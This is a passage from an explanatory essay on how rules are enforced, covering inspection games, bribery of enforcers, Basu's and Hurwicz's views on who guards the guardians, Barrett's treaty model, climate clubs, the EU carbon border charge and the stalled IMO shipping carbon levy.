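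A commitment to inspect is hard to keep because inspectors who never catch anyone will want to stop, and a minister looking for savings will want to end the inspections too. An authority can help keep them going by choosing whom to check by lottery and by paying inspectors for each check, whether or not they find anything.

A shortage of inspectors also changes the result. Suppose there are only enough to check 20% of people. With a fine of 40, an offender loses at most 8 points on average, so everyone breaks the rule, and the inspectors can't respond by checking more. A fine of 60 raises that maximum to 12, and the share of people who break the rule falls from 100% to 25%. Raising the fine further reduces only the number of checks. So even if Tsebelis is right about well-staffed agencies, a larger fine can help an agency that has too few inspectors.

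The sociologist Heiko Rauhut tested the inspection game in the laboratory with participants who could steal from one another and inspectors who could pay to check them. In his 2009 experiment, inspectors checked less when the punishment was heavier, as Tsebelis predicted. But participants also stole less, which the equilibrium doesn't predict. In a 2015 experiment, he raised the inspectors' reward for catching a thief. Theft fell, as predicted, but inspectors also checked more, although in theory they should have checked as often as before.

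In both experiments, people responded directly to their own rewards and penalties as well as to what the other side did. This makes sense because a thief can see at once that the fine has doubled but can only guess how much less often inspectors now check. So a heavier fine probably deters some people, though less than a calculation that assumes a fixed chance of detection would predict.

### Paying inspectors by the catch

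In the inspection game, a generous bonus for each offender caught seems to be a good policy, assuming inspectors can collect it only for genuine offenders. If they can also collect it for punishing innocent people, a larger bonus gives them a reason to do so.

Alam and Rai (2025), in *Profitable third-party punishment destabilizes cooperation*, found that people can become less cooperative when a punisher could profit from punishing them. In their experiments, one person received $20 and could keep it all or give half to someone else. A third person could then take $5 or $10 from the first, and in some cases received a bonus for doing so. In the first experiment, with 950 participants, people were less likely to share when the punisher could earn a bonus than when there was no punisher. An unpaid punisher made no clear difference.

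In a second experiment, people played 12 rounds, which let them learn what punishers did. Paid punishers took money from 72% of people who had kept everything and 23% of people who had shared. For unpaid punishers, the figures were 51% and 8%. With a $10 penalty, keeping the money therefore added about $4.90 to the average penalty under a paid punisher and $4.30 under an unpaid one. The bonus made punishment a slightly better deterrent on average, but both amounts were less than half of the $10 that sharing cost.

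Even so, people shared less when punishers were paid, starting in the first round, before anyone had been punished. Alam and Rai think people couldn't tell whether a paid punisher was upholding a rule or just making money, so they no longer took a penalty as a sign that keeping the money was wrong. In a later experiment, they told people that punishers could take money only from those who had kept everything. This removed most or all of the drop in sharing.

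People didn't expect this. Of 399 participants who stood to receive the shared money, 42.5% chose a paid punisher, 24.5% chose an unpaid one and 33% chose none. Those who chose paid punishers with severe penalties earned about 20% less than they would have with no punisher.

These results seem to conflict with the finding by Baumann and colleagues that fines deterred more when enforcers kept the money. The results may differ because of how much discretion the enforcer has. A bonus for catching fare dodgers is fairly safe if inspectors can earn it only by finding someone without a ticket. Offering a bonus is riskier when a police officer alone decides whether someone was driving dangerously.

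### Leaders who take bribes

An inspector who catches an offender can also take a bribe instead of imposing the fine. In the inspection game with a fine of 40, catching an offender is worth 8 points to the inspector, so any bribe between 8 and 40 leaves both of them better off than the fine. If they settle on 24, enforcement still works. The offender loses 24, and because the inspector now earns 24 from each offender, the share of people who break the rule falls to 2/24, or about 8%. The bribery harms the treasury and any innocent person whom the inspector threatens with a false charge.

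Bribes paid in advance are more damaging. If someone pays the inspector 6 points never to check them, that person gains 4 by breaking the rule every time, and the inspector gains 6 for doing nothing. Without bribes, each would average zero in equilibrium.

The psychologist Michael Muthukrishna and three colleagues added this possibility to a public goods game with a leader who could punish (result described in Muthukrishna, 2018, *Corruption, Cooperation, and the Evolution of Prosocial Institutions*). Players could keep their money, contribute it to the group or offer it to the leader. The leader could accept a player's offer, punish the player or do nothing.

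When players could offer bribes, contributions were 25% lower than in the same game without bribery. Contributions fell further when leaders had more power to punish, although more power usually raises contributions in games without bribery.

The group of 30 from the earlier table shows why. Each member has 20 points, and each contributed point returns 0.05 to every member. A member who contributes all 20 points gets 1 back, so keeping them saves 19. The leader also gets only 1 point from that contribution, so any bribe between 1 and 19 points leaves both better off. If the other 29 members each pay a bribe of 10, the leader collects 290 points, compared with the 29 the leader would have received from their contributions. The members end with 10 points each, compared with 30 under honest enforcement and 20 with no enforcement.

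A leader who can fine members only 5 points can't collect a bribe of 10, because they would rather risk the fine, but one who can fine them 20 can ask for almost 19. Larger fines therefore make an honest leader more effective but also let a corrupt one demand larger bribes.

Bribery is less tempting if contributions are worth more. In the three-person example, a player saves 10 by keeping everything, but the leader would lose 10 as well, so no bribe leaves both better off. (This assumes that the leader also shares in the good.)

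Muthukrishna and colleagues then tried two common remedies: showing everyone what the leader did, and giving the leader a larger stake in the public good, as Singapore does by linking ministers' pay to the country's economic performance. Both raised contributions if leaders were powerful or the public good was very productive, though not to the level without bribery. If leaders were weak and the good was less productive, openness had no effect or made things worse. Muthukrishna's explanation is that openness lets people see what others are doing, so where most people pay bribes, newcomers learn that bribery is normal and how much to offer. The results for leaders' stakes are harder to interpret because that version's design was ambiguous.

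The players were all in Canada, and those who had grown up in more corrupt countries accepted more bribes. Players whose families came from such countries but who had never lived there cooperated more than those whose families had been in Canada for at least three generations. This suggests that people learn bribery from their surroundings and can stop if they move, although emigrants and their children may not be typical of people in those countries.

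Societies differ widely in how corrupt their officials are, and the more corrupt ones tend to have more crime, less cooperation and weaker economies. In some theoretical models, however, a society can do well under corrupt enforcers who break the rules themselves but still punish everybody else. *Evolving Righteousness in a Corrupt World* notes that an earlier model of this kind predicted that all enforcers would be corrupt and that wellbeing would be higher where there was more corruption.

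### A law that officials ignore

The economist Kaushik Basu thinks the usual account of how laws work has a deeper flaw. In *The Republic of Beliefs* (2018), he points out that a law is only words on paper. Economists typically assume that a new fine changes the payoffs of the people it applies to, but those people pay nothing unless a police officer reports them, a judge convicts them and a clerk collects the money. These officials have their own interests too, and the law can't by itself make them do their jobs any more than it can make other people obey it.

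Suppose a town introduces a speed limit. An officer could already have stopped fast drivers and demanded money, and a judge could have backed the officer up. The law gives nobody a new physical ability, and the same combination of actions still leads to the same outcome. So if drivers slow down and officers fine the ones who don't, that pattern of behaviour must have been an equilibrium before the law existed, and in Basu's view the law made people expect it.

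Suppose an officer and a judge each gain 3 points if both enforce the limit, perhaps through promotion. An official who enforces it alone loses 2, and one who does nothing gets 0. If either official thinks the other will enforce the limit with probability *q*, enforcing it too yields 3*q* − 2(1 − *q*) on average, which is positive if *q* is above 40%. If each thinks there is a 20% chance that the other will act, neither enforces the limit and it has no effect. If publishing the limit raises that estimate to 60%, both enforce it and drivers face a real fine, even though the officials' payoffs haven't changed.

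Now suppose that enforcing the limit leaves an official 2 points worse off whatever the others do. No announcement will get officials to enforce it, because enforcement isn't an equilibrium. The town also needs something like a supervisor who fires idle officers, and Basu would ask what incentive the supervisor has to do that.

This helps explain why similar constitutions can have such different effects. Muthukrishna gives the example of Liberia, which modelled its institutions on those of the United States but has been far less successful. He argues that what the constitution says makes little difference if people don't believe that the law applies to everyone.

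People's willingness to contribute depends on what they expect of other citizens as well as of officials. A fine can make people give more by threatening them directly and by leading them to expect more from others. Shinada and Yamagishi separated these effects in an experiment with 157 Japanese students, who each received 800 yen and could give some of it to two other players. With no fine, students gave 240 yen on average. The average rose to 346 yen when only the student making the decision could be fined, and to 435 yen when all three players could be. Each student faced the same threat under both fines, so the extra 89 yen, nearly half of the total increase, came from expecting the others to give more. But students could trust the experimenters to collect the fines, so the study doesn't show that a group can create such expectations with a law that officials might ignore.

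Basu's argument leads back to the Roman poet Juvenal's question of who would guard the guards whom a husband hired to keep his wife faithful. The economist Leonid Hurwicz took up this question in his Nobel lecture, *But Who Will Guard the Guardians?* He had spent much of his career designing rules that lead selfish people to good outcomes, such as rules for choosing how much of a public good to provide. Such rules list the actions people may take. In reality, people can also lie, bribe the enforcers or ignore the rules, so a designer has to check that the rules still work when people have these options.

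Hurwicz didn't think the problem was hopeless. Inspectors can watch officials, and other inspectors can watch those inspectors. The chain can end with somebody who enforces the rules out of conviction, even against their own interests. Such people can be rare as long as they hold the right positions.

The chain can also form a circle, in which officials and citizens watch each other. Basu's account allows for this, since everyone in an equilibrium can act on what they expect from everyone else, with nobody at the top. The Brown students who solved political puzzles supplied one half of such a circle. But a circle of expectations can sustain a bad arrangement just as firmly. An officer who takes bribes may have to pass some of the money to a superior, who will punish any officer who refuses.

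Hurwicz's appeal to principle and Basu's appeal to expectations are compatible. If some judges are honest, officers can reasonably expect convictions, and even purely selfish officers will then bring cases. In the example above, if six judges in ten convict on principle, an officer who doesn't know which judge will hear the case does better by enforcing the law.

The simpler calculations, in which a fine changes people's payoffs, are still useful where enforcement is already reliable. A driver deciding whether to pay for parking in a well-run city can take the fine as given. The wardens get their salaries whether or not this driver pays, they have supervisors, and they can't gain much by letting someone off. The same is true of a small change to an established system, such as raising a parking fine from $50 to $60. The officials who collected the old fine have the same reasons to collect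 the new one.

The calculation becomes unreliable when the change is large enough to affect the enforcers. If the city raises the fine to $5,000, drivers will offer wardens large bribes, judges may refuse to convict, and wardens may issue fewer tickets. It is also unreliable if so many people disobey that the courts can't cope, or if the law is meant to restrain the officials who have to enforce it. In these cases, an authority has to work out what each official will gain by acting before it can say what the penalty is.

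## When no authority stands above the parties

The enforcers discussed so far, honest or corrupt, had power over people who couldn't simply opt out. But a state can avoid a treaty's penalties by not signing it, and most treaties let members leave. Under the 1997 Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases, a country that missed its target had to make up the shortfall in the next period, plus another 30%. Canada was heading for a large shortfall, so in 2011 it announced that it was leaving, and it never faced the penalty.

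The economist Scott Barrett (1999) lists migratory tuna, pollution of the Black Sea, the ozone layer and climate change among the international problems that resemble a prisoner's dilemma, at least in their simplest form.

### Ten countries and a treaty

In *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, Barrett (1994) asked what a treaty can achieve if no third party can enforce it. To illustrate the core of his argument, suppose each of ten countries can cut its emissions at a cost of 1, and each cut gives every country 0.3, including the one that makes it. A country that cuts alone loses 0.7, so without a treaty no country cuts. If all ten cut, each gains 10 × 0.3 − 1 = 2.

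Now suppose some countries sign a treaty, and the members cut only if doing so leaves them better off than if none of them cut.

| Members that cut | Gain of each member | Gain of each outsider | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | −0.1 | 0.9 | 6 |
| 4 | 0.2 | 1.2 | 8 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 10 |
| 9 | 1.7 | 2.7 | 18 |
| 10 | 2 | – | 20 |

A treaty with five members doesn't last. If one leaves, the other four still gain 0.2 each by cutting, so they carry on, and the country that left gets 1.2 instead of 0.5. But if a member leaves a treaty of four, the remaining three would lose 0.1 each by carrying on, so they stop, and the country that left gets 0 instead of 0.2. The fourth member therefore stays. Four is the only size at which no country wants to join or leave. The treaty produces a total gain of 8 out of a possible 20, and most of it goes to the six countries that don't cut.

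The treaty achieves a smaller share of the possible gain when that gain is larger. If each cut were worth 0.6 to every country, two members would be enough to make cutting worthwhile, so the treaty would shrink to two members and achieve a gain of 10 out of a possible 50. If each cut were worth only 0.12, nine countries would join, but the possible gain would be only 2, of which the treaty would achieve 1.8. The share also falls as the number of countries rises. With 100 countries and cuts worth 0.3, the treaty would still have only four members and would achieve 4% of the possible gain.

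The ten countries could try to avoid this by agreeing that nobody cuts unless everybody signs, like the mayor who would build the dike only if the whole town agreed to help. But they wouldn't stick to it. If nine sign and one refuses, each of the nine gains 1.7 if they go ahead anyway and nothing if they give up. The tenth country can see this, so it refuses and gains 2.7.

Because countries deal with each other repeatedly, Barrett built a second model with repeated play, in which countries can renegotiate after one of them cheats. A punishment that also hurts the punishers is then hard to sustain, because everyone would rather forgive the cheat and start again. Both models imply that treaties achieve little when many countries share the resource.

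Members could also pay outsiders to cut. Cutting costs an outsider a net 0.7 and gives the four members 1.2 between them, so they could pay it 0.8 and still gain 0.4. If they paid all six outsiders this way, all ten countries would cut. But each member would end with 0.8 and each outsider with 2.8, so countries would have even more reason to stay outside and wait for an offer.

### Choosing to be bound

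In *Institution Formation in Public Goods Games*, Kosfeld, Okada and Riedl tested voluntary entry in the laboratory. Players first chose whether to join an organisation that could penalise its own members for not contributing but had no power over anyone else. Those who joined then decided whether to put it into operation.

Suppose four players each have 20 points and a personal return of 0.4. If three of them bind themselves to give everything, each gets 24 points and the outsider gets 44. If all four do, each gets 32. Selfish players should accept an organisation of three, since 24 is better than the 20 they would have without it.

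In the experiment, groups formed organisations, and these raised both contributions and earnings. But players were often unwilling to go ahead if someone would be left outside to free ride. Refusing looks irrational, since they gave up points, but it makes the all-or-nothing threat believable, because a player who might otherwise stay out can expect the rest to abandon the organisation out of resentment.

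This seems to work only in very small groups. Detemple and Kosfeld (2025) found that such institutions almost never formed when the group grew from four members to eight or twelve. This isn't surprising if players insist on everyone joining. If each person independently has a 90% chance of joining, all four members join 66% of the time, but all twelve join only 28% of the time.

A treaty might attract more members by requiring less of them. Dannenberg, Lange and Sturm tested this in *On the Formation of Coalitions to Provide Public Goods*. As the theory predicts, few players joined when members had to do whatever was best for the members as a group. Contrary to the theory, a smaller requirement didn't bring in more players. Coalitions did better when each member could propose a minimum contribution and the lowest proposal bound them all. How members set the terms may therefore matter as much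 as how demanding the terms are.

### Climate clubs

In *Climate Clubs* (2015), the economist William Nordhaus proposed penalizing countries that stay out of a climate agreement. Members would charge at least a minimum price for carbon emissions at home and put a uniform tariff on all imports from nonmembers.

A tariff is easier to enforce than a fine. A country that owes a fine can refuse to pay, and nobody can send bailiffs. A tariff needs no cooperation from the country it penalises, because customs officers collect it in the importing country's own ports. It also costs the club less to carry out than a threat to stop cutting emissions. The members receive the revenue, and if they buy enough of an exporter's goods, the exporter may lower its prices to keep selling to them. (A very high tariff is another matter, since it mainly hurts the club's own consumers.)

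Suppose each club member's tariff costs each outsider 0.2 and costs the member nothing. An outsider facing the four-country treaty now gets 1.2 − 0.8 = 0.4, but would get 0.5 by joining, so it joins. The next outsider faces five tariffs and has even more reason to join, and so on until all ten countries have joined. If each tariff costs an outsider only 0.1, the treaty stays at four, because an outsider gets 0.8 and would get 0.5 by joining. But if all ten joined, none would leave, because a country that left would face nine tariffs and get 1.8 instead of 2. With the weaker tariff, the countries are in something like an assurance game, and the hard part is reaching eight members, when outsiders become better off joining.

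Nordhaus simulated a climate club in a model with 15 regions. Without a tariff on nonmembers, no club held together. With a minimum carbon price of $25 a tonne, a tariff of about 2% was enough to bring in nearly every region. At $50, the tariff had to be about 5%, and at $100, many regions stayed out even with a 10% tariff. Doubling the carbon price more than doubles the cost of joining, because regions make the cheapest emissions cuts first, while the same tariff does no more harm to those that stay out.

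His results assume that outsiders don't retaliate, and he wanted to change trade law to forbid it. Retaliation would be most dangerous at the start, when most countries are still outside the club. If each outsider's tariff cost each member 0.1, members of a four-country club facing six outsiders would lose 0.6 each, three times what they gain from the treaty. Members of a nine-country club facing one outsider would lose only 0.1 each. Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, agrees that a treaty has to enforce both participation and compliance, and that trade restrictions might do it. But he doubts that restrictions strong enough to work would be credible or that countries would see them as legitimate.

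The doubt about legitimacy is most serious for poor countries. Suppose cutting emissions costs one of the ten countries 3.5 instead of 1, because it has more urgent uses for the money, and each tariff costs it 0.4. If the other nine form a club, that country gets −0.9 by staying out and −0.5 by joining. So it joins, though it would have been better off with no treaty. The club could exempt such countries or give them some of the revenue, but then middle-income countries would have a reason to claim to be poor.

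### Europe's carbon border charge

The European Union has the nearest thing to a climate club's tariff. Factories in the EU have to hold permits for their emissions, and they can buy these permits at auction. Under the Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism, importers also have to pay for the emissions from making certain goods abroad. According to Balkan Green Energy News (2026), the mechanism has covered imports of aluminium, cement, electricity, iron and steel, hydrogen and fertilisers since January 1, 2026.

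Importers pay by handing in one certificate for each tonne of carbon dioxide. The certificate price follows the average price at the EU's own permit auctions (European Commission, *Price of CBAM certificates*). It was €75.36 for the first quarter of 2026 and €75.28 for the second (EUROMETAL, *European Commission announces Q2 2026 CBAM certificate price*, 2026), and €82.32 for the third (Crane, *SKDM’de üçüncü çeyrek fiyatı 82,32 euro*, 2026).

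Importers pay these prices on only part of their emissions, because EU factories still get many of their permits free and importers get a matching reduction. If making a tonne of steel abroad emits 2 tonnes of carbon dioxide and the reduction covers 1.3 tonnes, the importer pays for the remaining 0.7, or about €58 at the third-quarter price. The EU is phasing out the free permits, so the charge will rise.

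Importers cannot buy certificates until February 1, 2027, according to Silva (2026), in *European Commission outlines CBAM certificate purchase and surrender timetable*. They must hand in their first certificates, for 2026, by September 30, 2027, and Mondaq reports a penalty of €100 for each tonne they fail to cover. Importers who pay the penalty still owe the missing certificates, so paying it is never the cheaper option.

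It is therefore too early to measure the charge's effect on emissions abroad. Emissions from EU industry fell by 3.3% in 2025 (Silva, 2026, *EU industrial emissions fall as Commission outlines proposed CBAM extension*), but the charge did not yet apply.

Other governments have already responded to the EU's carbon border charge. *EU sets rules for deducting third-country carbon costs under CBAM* (Haas, 2026) reports that importers can deduct a carbon price the producer has paid at home, and that the rules the Commission set in November 2026 explicitly include Turkey's new emissions trading system. This gives exporting countries a reason to price carbon themselves, since they keep money that would otherwise go to the EU. Britain plans its own border charge from 2027, which *UK unveils indicative CBAM calculation values for 2027* (Silva, 2026) reports will cost importers significantly less than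 the EU's. Russia opened a dispute over the EU's charge at the World Trade Organization in 2025, and India has objected that the charge is unfair to developing countries.

The border charge puts much less pressure on governments than Nordhaus's tariff would. It applies to the carbon in a few goods, whereas his tariff would apply to everything an outsider exports to the club. A country that sells a tenth of its steel to Europe can send its cleanest steel there and sell the rest elsewhere, without changing how it makes steel. Manufacturers can also avoid the charge by turning steel into parts before shipping it, which is one reason the Commission has proposed extending the charge to 180 more steel and aluminium products. The charge is better suited to stopping European factories from losing business to dirtier rivals abroad.

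### The shipping charge

Barrett proposed breaking the climate problem into separate, linked agreements for different gases and sectors, each with its own means of enforcement. International shipping, which produces about 3% of the world's greenhouse gas emissions, looks like a promising sector. Ships have to call at ports, which is how Britain collected its light dues, and port authorities can inspect a ship whatever flag it flies. The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency that regulates shipping, can also adopt rules by a two-thirds majority, so no single government can veto them.

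In April 2025, IMO members voted 63 to 16 to approve a draft charge on ships over 5,000 gross tonnage. These ships produce 85% of the sector's carbon dioxide, according to the IMO (2025). Under the plan described in *Nations agree carbon-pricing system to steer shipping towards net-zero* (Gabbatiss, 2025), each ship would have two targets for its emissions per unit of energy used. In 2028 the easier target would be 4% below the reference level and the harder one 17% below. An owner would pay $380 for each tonne above the easier target and $100 for each tonne between the two.

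Suppose a ship burns ordinary fuel at the reference level and emits 10,000 tonnes in 2028. It misses the easier target by 400 tonnes, which costs $152,000, and the next 1,300 tonnes cost $130,000. The other 8,300 are free. The total is $282,000, or about $28 per tonne emitted. The shipowners' association had suggested a levy of $20 on every tonne, the EU $100, and Pacific island states at least $150. Researchers at University College London expected the compromise to raise $11–12 billion a year at first, but to cut emissions to only 10% below their 2008 level by 2030, short of the IMO's goal of at least 20%.

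The United States had walked out of the April talks. On October 10, 2025, a week before the final vote, it threatened retaliation, including tariffs and sanctions, against countries that voted for the charge, according to the Sabin Center for Climate Change Law's *State Department Blocks Global Carbon Tax from International Maritime Organization*. Members then voted 57 to 49, with 21 abstentions, to postpone the decision for a year, as Global Trade Review's *Momentum on landmark IMO net-zero deal “fading” after talks postponed* reports. The threats weren't necessarily decisive, but they were a climate club in reverse, with a large importer threatening to penalise countries for joining. Members of the four-country treaty gain only 0.2 each, so a threatened penalty of 0.3 would be enough to break it up.

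Some opponents weren't free riding in the usual sense either. Saudi Arabia and other oil producers sell the fuel that the charge is meant to move ships away from, so they might prefer no agreement even to one that exempted their own ships. In the ten-country example, every country gains from every cut, but a treaty is much harder to reach when some countries lose if it succeeds.

The postponed vote didn't take place in 2026. IMO members met in London from November 30 to December 4 and agreed only on an outline for a new text. Carbon Brief's *Deadlocked UN shipping talks yield compromise text that weakens climate regulations* (2026) reports that most members, including the EU, China and Brazil, still backed the original framework. The United States again led the opposition. According to The Maritime Executive's *IMO Defers Decarbonization Adoption With More Discussions Set for 2027* (2026),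 the head of the US Federal Maritime Commission threatened sanctions on the ships and cargo of states that supported the charge.

The IMO's secretary-general, Arsenio Dominguez, defended the decision not to force a vote, arguing that a divided membership would find it harder to write the detailed rules and certify fuels afterwards (Gao, 2026, *Global shipping emissions talks face hurdles as industry seeks regulatory certainty*). He has a point, since member states would have to do much of the enforcing. But seeking consensus gives the most reluctant countries much of the power of a veto.

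The outline replaces the two targets with a single target that would later split in two, and it doesn't set the size of the cuts. It also includes an idea from a group of countries including Saudi Arabia and Iraq to let owners who miss their targets invest in cleaner shipping instead of paying into a fund. They might also keep the returns. If the owner in the example invested the $282,000 and got $250,000 back, the penalty would shrink to $32,000. If the investment made a profit, the owner would gain money instead of paying a penalty.

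Under this outline, the rules would take effect in 2029 and ships would have to comply from January 1, 2030. Members will discuss the new text on April 8, 2027, and could resume the postponed session that October, according to The Shipping Tribune's *IMO moves towards convergence on new rules to cut ship emissions*. Tonga fears the paper only delays the main disputes, and Tuvalu's foreign minister has talked about going to the International Court of Justice.

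Delay is harmful because ships last for decades. The World Resources Institute's *Another Delay at IMO Leaves Shipping Industry Without the Certainty It Needs* (2026) warns that owners will keep ordering ships that burn fossil fuels. Shipping has become more efficient without a charge, with carbon intensity 33.1% lower in 2025 than in 2008, but it has barely begun to change fuels. The share of biofuels more than doubled in 2025 but reached only 1.2%.
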